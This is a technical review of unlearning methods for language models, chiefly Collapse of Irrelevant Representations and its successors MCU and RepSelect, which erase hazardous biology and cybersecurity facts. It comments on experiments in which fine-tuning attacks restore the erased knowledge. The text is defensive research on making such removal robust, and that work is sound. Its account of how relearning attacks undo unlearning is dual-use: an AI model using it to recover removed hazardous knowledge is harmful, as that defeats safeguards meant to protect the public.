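After each epoch, or full pass through the forget set, the software computes new means and components from the saved vectors. The first epoch has no components to remove yet, so it collects vectors without changing any weights. Sondej and Yang recompute the components every epoch because the directions drift as the model changes, but they think doing it less often would also work.

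CIR can use any unlearning loss, but Sondej and Yang designed a new one to go with it.

### Removing the mean and the components

Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the mean of the saved activations and $\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_k$ their top principal components. CIR cleans an activation $\mathbf{a}$ in two stages:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \left\langle \mathbf{a}, \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert} \right\rangle \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{a}_{\text{pure}} = \mathbf{a}' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle \mathbf{a}', \mathbf{v}_i \rangle\, \mathbf{v}_i$$

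The same formula cleans the output gradients.

The mean is removed in a separate step because principal components describe how vectors differ from one another. If every activation has a 4 in its first entry, that entry has no variance, so no principal component will point along it, even though the 4 may be the largest thing the activations have in common. Sondej and Yang treat the mean as a "0th" component and always remove it first.

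The cleaned vector has no projection onto any of the components, but it may have a small one onto the mean. The first stage removes the projection onto the mean, but the second can reintroduce some of it when it subtracts a component that is not orthogonal to the mean.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has four entries. It is $(4, 2, 1, 0)$ for a fact in the forget set and $(4, 2, 0, 1)$ for a harmless fact. Across the forget set, the first entry is always close to 4, the second varies widely around 0, and the other two vary only a little around 0. The mean then points along the first entry, and the top principal component points along the second.

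The two activations have a dot product of 20 and each has a length of $\sqrt{21}$, so their cosine is 20/21, or about 0.95. Removing the mean direction turns the forget activation into $(0, 2, 1, 0)$, and removing the top component leaves $(0, 0, 1, 0)$. The same two steps would turn the harmless activation into $(0, 0, 0, 1)$, so the cosine is now 0.

CIR cleans vectors only to compute updates. When the model later reads the harmless sentence, the full activation $(4, 2, 0, 1)$ still enters the matrix. To see that the harmless fact is safe anyway, take an update built from an activation $\mathbf{a}$ and an output gradient $\mathbf{g}$. For any input $\mathbf{b}$, it changes the matrix's output by

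$$(\mathbf{g} \otimes \mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{g}\,(\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b})$$

apart from the step size. With the original forget activation, $\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}$ is 21 for the forget fact and 20 for the harmless one, so the update affects them almost equally. With the cleaned activation, the numbers are 1 and 0.

Cleaning also makes the update much smaller. It has reduced the forget activation's length from 4.6 to 1, and if the output gradient shrinks by the same factor, the update is 21 times smaller. A step size that suits ordinary updates would then hardly change the model. Sondej and Yang rescale every update to a fixed length, as they did in MUDMAN. They say they do this for stability and note that this length effectively serves as the learning rate.

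Rescaling doesn't restore all the lost effect. If the cleaned activation is stretched back to a length of 4.6, it becomes $(0, 0, 4.6, 0)$, and its dot product with the forget activation is 4.6, compared with 21 for the original update of the same size. CIR therefore needs larger steps to change the forget fact's output by the same amount, which is acceptable as long as those steps do little harm elsewhere.

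The filter also changes which tokens matter most. Suppose the word "the" in the same sentence has the activation $(4, 2, 0.1, 0)$. Before cleaning, this is about as long as the activation for the forget fact, so if their output gradients are equally long, the two tokens contribute about equally to the update. After cleaning, its length is 0.1, and it contributes only a tenth as much as the forget-fact token. Rescaling the total update keeps this ratio.

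But the cleaned update can affect a harmless fact more than the forget fact if the two share something rare. Suppose a second harmless fact has the activation $(1, 0, 3, 0)$, perhaps a sentence about French rivers when the forget fact is about Paris. The original update affects it a third as much as the forget fact (7 compared with 21). The cleaned update affects it three times as much (3 compared with 1), because the filter removes everything except the third entry. The filter doesn't use any information about which rare directions matter to harmless text. Only the output-gradient filter or training on retain texts can protect such a fact.

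### Common as a stand-in for irrelevant

Sondej and Yang considered it far too tedious to define the irrelevant directions by hand, so they assume that a representation found in many of the training texts is probably irrelevant to any single fact. In a forget set of a hundred separate facts, whatever is specific to one fact appears in about 1% of the texts, while the meaning of "is" appears in most of them.

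Xiao and colleagues object that this method does not necessarily follow from the idea behind it, which is to avoid damaging representations that hazardous and harmless texts share. The components show what hazardous texts have in common with one another, and CIR includes no check of whether harmless texts use the same directions. For hazardous biology, the directions common to hazardous texts overlap considerably with those harmless texts use, but the top components also carry much of what distinguishes hazardous texts from harmless ones, so CIR must be discarding some useful signal.

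Sondej and Yang report that CIR works best when the components are computed on the forget set, although harmless text would be a more direct source. Using the forget set is also convenient because the unlearning passes have already produced the necessary vectors. Sondej and colleagues compared the two sources again with RepSelect, which weakens the top directions instead of deleting them. In the version they used for their main experiments, components from the forget set worked better on hazardous biology. In a version that weakens the directions more strongly, results from the two sources differed by no more than 0.8 percentage points on both biology and cybersecurity. The forget set therefore seems a reasonable source for hazardous facts, even if the argument for it is indirect.

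### How many components

Sondej and Yang chose the number of components by grid search. They unlearned cybersecurity facts from Llama 3.1 8B with many combinations, attacked each resulting model by fine-tuning until the attack stopped making progress, and compared the accuracies afterwards. These runs used the circuit-breaker loss on layers 6 to 15, with no retain training, and stopped once disruption reached 0.2%. A coarser search over a wider range allowed 0.5% disruption.

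The final version of Collapse of Irrelevant Representations removes 24 components from the activations and 36 from the output gradients. Results were about equally good anywhere between 12 and 48 for both, so a developer wouldn't need to tune these numbers precisely. Removing the first few activation components was crucial, and removing only the mean worked poorly. For a matrix that reads from the residual stream, 24 components are only about 0.6% of the 4,096 directions, but they contain much of what the texts share.

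RepSelect benefits from more components. When Sondej and colleagues took the components from the forget set, robustness improved up to 128 components and then changed little up to 1,024. RepSelect and CIR may differ here because RepSelect weakens the strongest directions most and the weakest chosen ones hardly at all, so including too many does little harm. CIR deletes every chosen direction completely, and a long enough list would eventually include directions specific to the facts.

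Xiao and colleagues tested whether the mean deserves separate treatment in their own method, which they ran on top of CIR and which removes common directions inside the loss. On biology, post-attack accuracy was 26.4% when they removed the mean separately and 35.4% when they removed only ordinary principal components. On cybersecurity, the choice made almost no difference (31.6% and 31.7%). These results don't test the effect of removing the mean in CIR's own filter.

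Filtering both the activations and the output gradients appears to be worthwhile. In the more heavily weakened version of RepSelect, which uses components from the retain set, filtering both beat filtering either one alone in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Filtering only the output gradients barely helped there, which fits the grid search for CIR, where the first activation components mattered most.

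Sondej and Yang filter and train only the MLP modules, because models are thought to store knowledge there and because a filter for attention would be complicated and would depend on how each model implements attention. Sondej and colleagues leave the question of whether filtering would also help in attention to future work.

### Why the cosine is a poor target

CIR also needs an unlearning loss. Sondej and Yang first tried losses on the model's output, but the best of these left the model able to recognise answers in multiple-choice questions, so they turned to losses that disrupt intermediate representations. Circuit breakers were the best existing method of this kind.

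Sondej and Yang noticed that training can lower the cosine similarity in the circuit-breaker loss without removing anything, by adding a large vector in some other direction. The original content is still there, but it makes up a smaller share of the total. Suppose that the original vector is $(3, 4)$, which has a length of 5:

| Edited vector | Length | Cosine with the original | Dot product with the original, divided by 25 |
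| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(3, 4)$, unchanged | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| $(-37, 34)$, the original plus $(-40, 30)$ | 50 | 0.10 | 1 |
| $(0.3, 0.4)$, a tenth of the original | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 |

By cosine similarity, the second vector is almost completely broken, although it still contains all of $(3, 4)$ along with a much larger vector that later layers have never received. The third is untouched by the same measure, although nine tenths of the original is gone. The dot product correctly shows that the original is intact in the second vector and mostly gone from the third.

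The cosine's gradient makes the problem worse. Because the cosine ignores length, its gradient is always at right angles to the current vector, and a step in that direction makes the vector longer. Training changes the weights rather than the activation directly, so activations only tend to lengthen. The gradient is also zero at the start, apart from rounding errors, because an unchanged vector has a cosine of 1, the highest possible value. The dot product has neither problem because its gradient is the original vector, so each step directly reduces the part of the activation that lies along the original.

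Sondej and Yang compared three losses in runs that all used CIR. One lowered the cosine, one lowered the dot product, and one shrank the activations. The dot-product loss disrupted the model much less than the cosine loss for the same amount of unlearning. The activations at layer 6 grew under the cosine loss, as the explanation predicts.

### Breaking the MLP outputs

Sondej and Yang also changed where the loss applies. Circuit breakers act on the residual stream, which contains everything that attention and MLP modules have added so far. The new loss acts on each MLP module's output before the model adds it to the stream.

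A simplified example with a single module shows why this could do less damage. Suppose the stream is $(9, 3)$ when it reaches an MLP module, and the module adds $(1, 2)$, which makes $(10, 5)$. The smallest change to the module's output that would bring the stream's dot product with $(10, 5)$ down to zero is to add $(-9, -3)$ instead, a change of length 11.2. Most of that change would cancel what earlier layers had added. Bringing the dot product of the module's own output with $(1, 2)$ down to zero only requires the module to stop adding $(1, 2)$, a change of length 2.2. In a real model, the change would be spread across many modules, but they would still have to cancel information that no MLP module had added.

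With $\mathbf{m}$ for the module's current output at a token and $\mathbf{m}_{\text{orig}}$ for the original model's output, the MLP breaking loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLP}} = \frac{\text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{m} \cdot \mathbf{m}_{\text{orig}}\right)}{\bar{n}^2}$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the original MLP outputs. The loss starts at about 1 for a token of average length and falls to 0 when the new output is at right angles to the old one. As in circuit breakers, ReLU stops training from pushing it any further.

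Dividing by $\bar{n}^2$ keeps the layers in balance. Later layers have longer output vectors, and without the division, a layer whose outputs are ten times as long would start with a loss a hundred times as large. Xiao and colleagues used this circuit-breaker variant to measure recovery, though they write it with the length of each token's own output instead of the average. Every token's loss then starts at exactly 1, whereas using the average gives more weight to tokens with unusually long outputs.

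This loss works well with the filter because its output gradient in the last matrix of an MLP module points along $\mathbf{m}_{\text{orig}}$, apart from what flows back from the losses in later layers. If the module's outputs for a hundred facts all contain a large general part, the output gradients contain it too, and the filter removes it. The update then mainly targets the part of the output that differs from fact to fact, such as a push towards "Paris".

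Sondej and Yang leave the start-of-text token out of the loss. In these models, a token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the start token has the same representation in every text, harmful or not. Breaking that representation would disrupt the model's processing of all texts.

For training on the retain set, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations keeps the loss term from circuit breakers. This retaining loss acts on the whole residual stream, while the forgetting loss acts on the MLP outputs.

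### Which layers to target

To choose the layers, Sondej and Yang applied three methods to five ranges of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives accuracy on cybersecurity questions after a fine-tuning attack, so lower is better. The runs allowed 0.5% disruption and used no retain training. They sampled the model's answer according to its probabilities instead of taking the top-scoring option.

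| Method | Layers 0–6 | Layers 6–12 | Layers 12–18 | Layers 18–24 | Layers 24–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breaking | 55.2% | 57.2% | 57.3% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| CIR with circuit breaking | 51.0% | 43.7% | 52.3% | 52.9% | 51.4% |
| CIR with MLP breaking | 47.4% | 37.4% | 44.5% | 48.2% | 41.0% |

In layers 6 to 12, adding CIR to circuit breaking lowered post-attack accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, and changing the loss lowered it by another 6.3. CIR and the new loss each helped in every layer range, which is better evidence for both than the result in any single range. Circuit breaking alone achieved almost nothing in any range, but Sondej and Yang tested it without the retain training it normally relies on to limit the damage. A fairer comparison needs separately tuned baselines with retain training.

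Sondej and Yang put the benefit of targeting MLP outputs at 40%. They do not say whether the circuit-breaking rows in this search used the cosine or the dot product. If those rows used the cosine, the difference between the last two rows combines the effects of both changes to the loss, and only part of it comes from targeting MLP outputs.

The evidence for using layers 6 to 12 is weaker than the evidence for CIR itself. With MLP breaking, layers 24 to 30 came second, only 3.6 points behind, and the layers between did worse. Sondej and Yang's analysis of individual cybersecurity questions covered 28 test questions, and if this search used a similar number, that gap would be about one question. However, layers 6 to 12 were also the best range for CIR with circuit breaking, by more than 7 points.

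Choosing early layers also saves computation, since neither the forward nor the backward pass on forget texts has to go beyond layer 12. But the forgetting loss then never changes the later MLP modules, so any part of a fact that they store stays in the weights, as it does with RMU.

### When the common part is the target

Sondej and Yang warn that their assumption suits facts but not tendencies such as deceptiveness or power-seeking. A tendency can appear in many texts on unrelated topics, so its representation may be one of the common directions that CIR removes from the update.

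Suppose, for example, the forget set consists of flattering replies about four topics, with the activations $(3, 1, 0)$, $(3, -1, 0)$, $(3, 0, 1)$ and $(3, 0, -1)$. The first entry represents flattery, and the other two represent the topic. The mean is $(3, 0, 0)$, so CIR's first stage would remove the flattery component from the activations and leave only the topic components. The update would then make the model worse at discussing those topics without making it flatter users less.

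A poorly chosen forget set could cause the same problem with facts. If it contained only rewordings of "The capital of France is Paris", the link between France and Paris would be common to every text, and CIR would protect that link from the update. The filter works only if the forget set contains many different facts, so that no single one dominates the mean or the top components. For the same reason, CIR may protect knowledge that underlies a whole group of hazardous facts. If half the forget set concerned one pathogen, a direction representing that pathogen could rank among the top components, even if it rarely appeared in harmless texts.

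Computing the components on harmless texts would avoid this, since a harmful trait or a particular pathogen should be rare there. Sondej and colleagues' later results partly support this. In the version of RepSelect with stronger weakening, components from the retain set did better than those from the forget set on flattering replies, texts about animal abuse and facts about real people, in all three models tested. Those runs omitted the extra step that RepSelect normally uses to bring out a hidden tendency before unlearning it.

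## How projection compares with circuit breakers after relearning

Sondej and Yang tested CIR against two baselines, Gradient Difference and circuit breakers, on biology and cybersecurity facts that Llama 3.1 8B had already learned. Circuit breakers were the stronger baseline, so the paper's main claims are about how much CIR outperforms them.

### The original experiment

The questions came from Deeb and Roger's reduced WMDP set. Sondej and Yang kept only those with answers shorter than 60 characters, because longer answers consisted mostly of harmless words. They also dropped questions on which the model scored worse than chance, since it had nothing to unlearn there. This left 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions. Sondej and Yang used about a fifth to develop the method and held out the rest, 112 in biology and 165 in cybersecurity, for the final comparison.

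GPT-4.1 wrote short sentences stating the fact behind each question, and three sentences per question went into the forget set. For a question about the capital of France, these would be "Paris is the capital of France" and two rewordings. The retain sets were ordinary web pages about biology and computing.

The test followed Deeb and Roger's design. Each method unlearned all the held-out facts. The attack then fine-tuned the model on 80% of them for 100 epochs, and the test used the other 20%. The score is the average probability that the model gives to the right answer, which moves in finer steps than a count of correct answers. The test is still small, with only about 22 questions in biology and 33 in cybersecurity, so one question can change the score by up to about 4.5 percentage points in biology and 3 in cybersecurity.

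Accuracy fluctuates during an attack and can fall again if the attack goes on too long. Sondej and Yang therefore averaged accuracy over windows of ten epochs and reported the highest average, which in effect lets the attacker stop when accuracy peaks.

The researchers stopped CIR once the loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, neither baseline lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they let the baselines run until the loss had risen by 3%.

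Sondej and Yang present the results as curves and ratios, without a table of final accuracies. They describe CIR's robustness in biology as near ideal. In cybersecurity, CIR also beat both baselines, but the attack restored a significant part of the accuracy. Running CIR until WikiText loss had risen by 1% added almost no forgetting that survived the attack. The probability of the model writing out the hazardous answer kept dropping during this extra training, so the model was still forgetting, but in a way that fine-tuning could undo. That accuracy had already reached the level of guessing is therefore probably not the full explanation.

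In this comparison, the retain term reversed circuit breakers' forgetting of cybersecurity facts partway through the run. Stopping the run when forgetting was greatest would not have helped. Sondej and Yang attacked the model from that point and found it even less robust than the model at the end of the run.

### What the multiples mean

The abstract of the paper's current version claims an "over 30×" greater reduction in post-attack accuracy than circuit breakers achieve. With $A_0$ for the original model's accuracy, and $A_{\text{CIR}}$ and $A_{\text{CB}}$ for the accuracies after unlearning and the attack, the multiple is

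$$R = \frac{A_0 - A_{\text{CIR}}}{A_0 - A_{\text{CB}}}$$

Suppose the original model scores 60% and the CIR model scores 40% after the attack. If the circuit-breaker model scores 58%, CIR's drop is 10 times as large. If it scores 59.5%, CIR's drop is 40 times as large, although CIR has done no better. This multiple grows without limit as the circuit-breaker model's drop approaches zero.

That drop must have been small. In a later rerun with the same kinds of questions, the original model scored 64.0% in biology. Guessing gives 25%, so even perfect forgetting would lower accuracy by only about 39 points. A multiple of 30 therefore limits circuit breakers' drop to roughly 1.3 points, and a multiple of 80 limits it to roughly half a point, both well below the value of a single question on this test.

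This may be why the multiples differ so much between versions of the paper. The workshop abstract by Sondej and Yang gives 30 for biology and 6 for cybersecurity, while the first preprint gives 80 and 30. If CIR's drop in biology was 35 points, the multiple would rise from 30 to 80 if circuit breakers' drop changed from about 1.2 points to 0.4. Sondej and colleagues later used the same kind of ratio to describe RepSelect, and their figures, which ranged from 4 to 40, need the same caution.

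The rerun, by Xiao and colleagues, also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. On cybersecurity, the original model scored 57.6%. CIR with the MLP breaking loss left 37.2% after the attack, a drop of 20.4 points. Dividing this by the drop for each method without CIR gives:

| Method without CIR | Accuracy after the attack | Drop from 57.6% | CIR's drop as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
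| NPO | 57.1% | 0.5 points | 41 |
| Gradient Difference | 57.0% | 0.6 points | 34 |
| MLP breaking | 55.8% | 1.8 points | 11 |
| RMU | 54.6% | 3.0 points | 7 |

Xiao and colleagues call the second method gradient ascent, but they combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, which makes it Gradient Difference. The four methods finished within 2.5 points of one another. On a fifth of the 203 questions, or about 41, that spread is roughly one question, yet the multiple ranges from 7 to 41.

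In biology, the ratio is meaningless for two of these methods because their drops are negative. Gradient Difference finished at 69.0% and NPO at 66.7%, both above the original model's 64.0%. The attack must have taught the model something useful, perhaps the format of the questions or some general biology. Deeb and Roger accounted for this by giving the original model the same fine-tuning, but the rerun's tables include no such control. If the attack would also have raised the original model's score, measuring from 64.0% understates how much each method made the model forget.

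The claimed "30×" less disruption is the ratio of the two stopping thresholds that Sondej and Yang chose, 3% for the baselines and 0.1% for CIR. It doesn't measure how much more damage circuit breakers inherently do. The comparison still favours CIR, because the baselines did worse despite being allowed 30 times as much disruption.

In Sondej and Yang's layer search, which held every method to the same limit on disruption, adding CIR to circuit breaking lowered accuracy after the attack by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the layers.

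### The 2026 rerun

Xiao and colleagues used the full sets of 144 and 203 questions, the same kind of forget sentences and the same 100-epoch attack. They also tested on Deeb and Roger's historical dates, with a shorter attack of 30 epochs. They were developing their own method, so they had no particular reason to favor CIR.

Their rerun doesn't include Zou and colleagues' original version of circuit breakers. The closest method it includes is MLP breaking, the variant that Sondej and Yang built for CIR. Running MLP breaking with and without the filter tests projection more cleanly than the original comparison, where CIR and circuit breakers also used different losses. The arrows below go from accuracy after unlearning to accuracy after the attack.

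| Facts and original accuracy | Forgetting loss | Without CIR | With CIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity, 57.6% | MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 20.2% → 37.2% |
| Cybersecurity, 57.6% | RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 28.0% → 50.5% |
| Biology, 64.0% | MLP breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| Biology, 64.0% | RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 27.9% → 47.6% |
| Historical dates, 68.4% | MLP breaking | 27.0% → 51.5% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
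| Historical dates, 68.4% | RMU | 33.0% → 64.3% | 30.7% → 37.4% |

CIR lowered post-attack accuracy in all six comparisons. With MLP breaking, CIR lowered it by 18.6 points in cybersecurity and 29.1 in biology, or about eight test questions in each. The attack regained 94% of the lost accuracy in cybersecurity without CIR and 45% with it. In biology, it regained 85% without CIR and 18% with it. This is good evidence from a second research group that filtering the updates makes forgetting last longer.

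With RMU, the improvement on the hazardous topics was much smaller, at 4.1 points in cybersecurity (less than two questions) and 2.2 in biology (less than one). Differences this small could easily be noise. A developer who added CIR to an existing RMU pipeline might gain little robustness, although general performance would drop less.

The two losses may differ because of where they push the model's activations. RMU moves the activations for every forget text to the same random point, so much of its output gradient is common to all the texts. CIR filters out what is common, so it may be removing a large part of the signal that RMU depends on. MLP breaking pushes each output away from its own original value, which differs from fact to fact, so more of its signal should pass through the filter.

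That explanation fits the hazardous topics but not the dates, where CIR helped RMU more than it helped MLP breaking (26.9 points compared with 12.1). RMU with CIR also had a larger budget on the dates, where it was allowed to raise the WikiText loss by 10%, compared with about 1% or less on the other topics. The larger budget may have let the filtered update change the model more, or the combination may work better on the dates for some other reason. It is hard to say which, because nobody has run RMU with CIR at equal budgets across the three datasets.

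The rerun also holds a different quantity constant. Sondej and Yang limited disruption and measured how much forgetting survived relearning. Xiao and colleagues set a separate WikiText threshold for each method so that accuracy after unlearning was close to 25%, then measured how much accuracy returned. To reach that accuracy without CIR, MLP breaking had to raise WikiText loss by 13% in cybersecurity and 36% in biology.

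In the discussion of *Unlearning needs to be more selective progress report*, a post about an earlier selective technique, the author was unsure whether comparisons should hold computing time, disruption or the amount of unlearning constant. For developing new techniques, the author preferred to skip retain training, unlearn up to a small disruption threshold and compare how much each technique had unlearned. This is a sensible way to find selective updates quickly, but it can make a method that relies on retain training look worse than it would in practice.

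Together, the two experiments answer an objection that neither answers alone, which is that Sondej and Yang stopped training with circuit breakers before the model had forgotten enough. In the rerun, the closely related MLP breaking loss removed almost all the measurable knowledge and severely damaged general performance, yet the attack still restored most of that knowledge.

### Recovery without much disruption

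Sondej and Yang's rule is that forgetting lasts when it doesn't disrupt the model's general performance. The cybersecurity result for MLP breaking with CIR fits this rule poorly, because WikiText loss rose by only 0.1% but the relearning attack still raised accuracy from 20.2% to 37.2%.

The problem is clearer in a second run from the rerun. Xiao and colleagues saved the model after 96 steps, when WikiText loss had risen by 0.01% and cybersecurity accuracy was 23.6%. The attack raised that model's accuracy to 38.9%. If a 0.01% rise in loss counts as disruption, almost all unlearning would count as disruptive.

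Some of the rise from 20.2% is probably not recovered knowledge. The first five points only bring the score back to the 25% expected from guessing. Reporting the highest window of a fluctuating curve also slightly raises every post-attack figure, which matters most for models near 25%.

Guessable questions could explain more of the higher score. On the 28 cybersecurity questions that Sondej and Yang examined, always choosing the longest option would have scored 43%, which is above 37.2%. But when Xiao and colleagues added their own projection step to the same method, accuracy after the same attack was 31.6%. That model was tested on the same questions and could have used the same shortcut, so guessing can't easily explain all of the higher score.

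Multiple-choice accuracy may also exaggerate recovery in another way. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that only 40–47% of the answers that unlearned models got right again after an attack appeared genuine. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. In the same paper, fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised WMDP accuracy for five of six unlearning methods. CIR was not among the methods tested, so its share of genuine answers could be quite different. The same exaggeration would apply to CIR's baselines, which makes the gap between two methods more trustworthy than their absolute scores.

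Sondej and Yang could also reply that the rule was based on a different measure of disruption. In the 50 runs behind it, they measured the loss on the retain set's web pages about computing, whereas Xiao and colleagues report the loss on WikiText. An update could damage what the model knows about software without making it noticeably worse at predicting articles on other subjects. The retain loss may well have risen by more than 0.1% in the rerun, in which case the original pattern could still hold.

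This defence saves the rule but makes it less useful. Sondej and Yang used WikiText to decide when to stop CIR in the main comparison, and a developer who copied that procedure would see a rise of 0.1% and conclude that the forgetting was safe. In the rerun, the same rise accompanied a recovery of 17.0 points in cybersecurity and 7.6 in biology. A low WikiText loss is worth having for its own sake, but a developer would still have to run the attack to find out whether the knowledge returns.

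### Fairness to circuit breakers

Both experiments attack the model by fine-tuning it, but Zou and colleagues built circuit breakers to withstand adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks. The post-attack accuracies above therefore don't show which method better resists jailbreaks. Xiao and colleagues list jailbreaks and quantization among the threats they did not evaluate.

The training data also differ. Sondej and Yang trained circuit breakers on three sentences for each of a few hundred facts, whereas Zou and colleagues used a wide range of harmful replies. The narrower data are a reasonable way to test whether the loss can erase facts, but they leave out much of what circuit breakers were good at. A company that serves a model only through a chat window would learn little from this comparison about whether to replace its circuit breakers.

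The baselines also received less tuning than CIR. For each method, Sondej and Yang picked a high but safe retain learning rate by hand, then tried five logarithmically spaced unlearning rates across a roughly twentyfold range. None of the best runs used a rate at either end of that range, so testing a wider range of rates probably wouldn't have helped much. But for CIR, they also chose the layers, loss and number of components through separate searches on the development questions.

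(Their appendix says that they then selected the run with the highest post-attack accuracy for each method. That is presumably a slip for the lowest, because a high score means that the attack succeeded.)

Fixing the retain rate first could matter for circuit breakers in particular, because searching both rates together might have found a better balance and prevented the reversal in cybersecurity. A reader of *Unlearning needs to be more selective progress report* raised a similar doubt about its baseline. The author agreed that a smaller forgetting rate would have let the retain training keep up better, but said it would still be imperfect and take much longer.

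Better balance would probably not have closed the gap. With retain training, the model forgot and then recovered. Sondej and Yang used no retain training in the layer search, so it could not have reversed the forgetting there, but circuit breaking still finished between 55.2% and 57.3% because the disruption budget ran out before much lasting forgetting had taken place. Careful tuning for this task might improve circuit breakers by several points, but they would need to improve by roughly 30 to match CIR in biology.

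Sondej and Yang ran the comparison on a single model. Xiao and colleagues later tried MLP breaking with CIR on Gemma2-9B, from Google, and Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba:

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology | Historical dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.3% → 30.3% | 27.8% → 33.3% | 30.0% → 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.0% → 41.7% | 26.6% → 35.5% | 39.4% → 40.6% |

The method clearly works outside Llama, and on Gemma the attack recovered only 4.0 points in cybersecurity. On Qwen it recovered 13.7 points, close to the Llama result, so the weakness in cybersecurity is less likely to be specific to Llama. Most of the forgetting survived on both Gemma and Qwen, but neither was also tested without CIR, so it is unclear how much projection contributed. All three models have eight or nine billion weights, far fewer than the leading open-weight models.

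## Two later projection methods: Minor Component Unlearning and RepSelect

CIR did not fully prevent recovery in cybersecurity, where fine-tuning on other facts raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 20.2% to 37.2%. Two methods from 2026 keep the idea of projecting out common directions but apply it at a different point. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which Xiao and colleagues published in May, builds the projection into the forgetting loss. RepSelect, which Sondej and colleagues released in June, weakens the common directions in the accumulated weight gradient and then updates the model in a single step.

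### A projection inside the loss

Before unlearning begins, MCU runs the forget set through the original model and collects the representations on which the loss will act. For RMU these are the activations at the chosen layer, and for MLP breaking they are the outputs of the MLP modules. MCU then finds the direction of their mean, $\mathbf{v}_0$, and their top $K-1$ principal components. Removing all $K$ directions from a vector $\mathbf{h}$ gives

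$$P(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} - \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}_i \rangle\, \mathbf{v}_i$$

CIR removes similar directions from the vectors that make up the weight update. MCU leaves the update alone and changes what the loss measures. With $\mathbf{m}$ for a module's current output at a token and $\mathbf{m}_{\text{orig}}$ for the original output, the MLP breaking loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{P(\mathbf{m}) \cdot P(\mathbf{m}_{\text{orig}})}{\lVert P(\mathbf{m}_{\text{orig}}) \rVert^2}\right)$$

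Suppose a module's original output for "The capital of France is" is $(10, 1)$. The first component, 10, lies along a direction that all the forget texts share, and the second, 1, is a push towards "Paris".

| Edited output | Ordinary MLP breaking loss | Loss with MCU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $(10, 1)$, unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| $(0, 1)$, shared part gone | 0.01 | 1 |
| $(10, 0)$, push towards "Paris" gone | 0.99 | 0 |

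Removing the shared part nearly minimizes the ordinary loss but leaves the push towards "Paris" intact. With MCU, only weakening that push lowers the loss.

The RMU version replaces the forgetting term with $\lVert P(\mathbf{h}) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2$, where $c\,\mathbf{u}$ is still the random target. Xiao and colleagues write its gradient as proportional to $P(\mathbf{h}) - c\,\mathbf{u}$, which would leave a component along the dominant directions whenever the random target has one. But differentiating the loss applies the projection a second time, so the gradient is actually proportional to $P(P(\mathbf{h}) - c\,\mathbf{u})$. The second projection removes that component, which makes the filter a little stricter than they claim.

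### What MCU adds to CIR

Xiao and colleagues ran both losses with and without CIR. The table gives accuracy after the fine-tuning attack on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Facts | Loss | Neither | MCU only | CIR only | CIR and MCU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | MLP breaking | 55.8% | 52.0% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 54.6% | 53.9% | 50.5% | 43.3% |
| Biology | MLP breaking | 58.8% | 57.5% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
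| Biology | RMU | 49.8% | 48.7% | 47.6% | 39.5% |
| Historical dates | MLP breaking | 51.5% | 49.5% | 39.4% | 30.9% |
| Historical dates | RMU | 64.3% | 54.9% | 37.4% | 33.7% |

Adding MCU to CIR lowered post-attack accuracy by 3.3 to 8.5 points. With MLP breaking, the improvement on the hazardous topics is about two test questions in cybersecurity and one in biology. A gain that small is not convincing on its own, but MCU helped in all six comparisons.

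Xiao and colleagues prefer to report how much accuracy rises during the attack. On that measure, MCU looks much better in cybersecurity, with a rise of 5.7 points compared with 17.0 without it. Part of the difference arises because the model with MCU started at 25.9% and the one without it at 20.2%. To remove this effect, the researchers attacked checkpoints from both runs that had forgotten roughly the same amount.

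| Facts | CIR only | CIR and MCU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | 23.6% → 38.9% | 23.9% → 32.6% |
| Biology | 23.2% → 29.6% | 22.8% → 25.4% |

The advantage remains, at 6.3 points in cybersecurity and 4.2 in biology. MCU took more steps to reach this result, 208 instead of 96 in cybersecurity and 231 instead of 154 in biology.

The gain in biology depends on removing enough directions. With $K = 2$, accuracy after the attack was 36.7%, worse than CIR alone. With $K = 4$ it was 24.3%, and it stayed between 24% and 27% up to $K = 32$. A 12-point drop from removing two more directions is odd, and it suggests that individual runs can vary by more than the gain itself. Still, all four runs with $K$ of 4 or more did better than CIR alone, and $K = 8$, the setting Xiao and colleagues reported, was the worst of the four. In cybersecurity the choice of $K$ hardly mattered.

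The example above suggests one reason why changing the loss helps even though CIR already removes common directions from the output gradients. If CIR allows training to change only the second entry of $(10, 1)$, the ordinary loss doesn't reach zero until that entry is −100, because it has to cancel the contribution of the unchanged 10. Training would then continue far past 0, where the information about Paris is gone, and write it back with the opposite sign. With MCU, training stops at 0. This fits the cybersecurity run, where CIR alone took accuracy well below guessing. The biology runs started from nearly the same accuracy with and without MCU, so overshooting probably isn't the whole explanation.

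Xiao and colleagues also combined CIR with sharpness-aware minimisation, which flattens the loss surface around the unlearned model. With MLP breaking, this combination reached 28.5% after the attack in cybersecurity, better than MCU's 31.6%, but it did worse in biology (31.4%) and on the dates (36.9%). CIR most needed improvement in cybersecurity, so their summary that flattening offers "limited robustness improvements" seems too harsh for this case.

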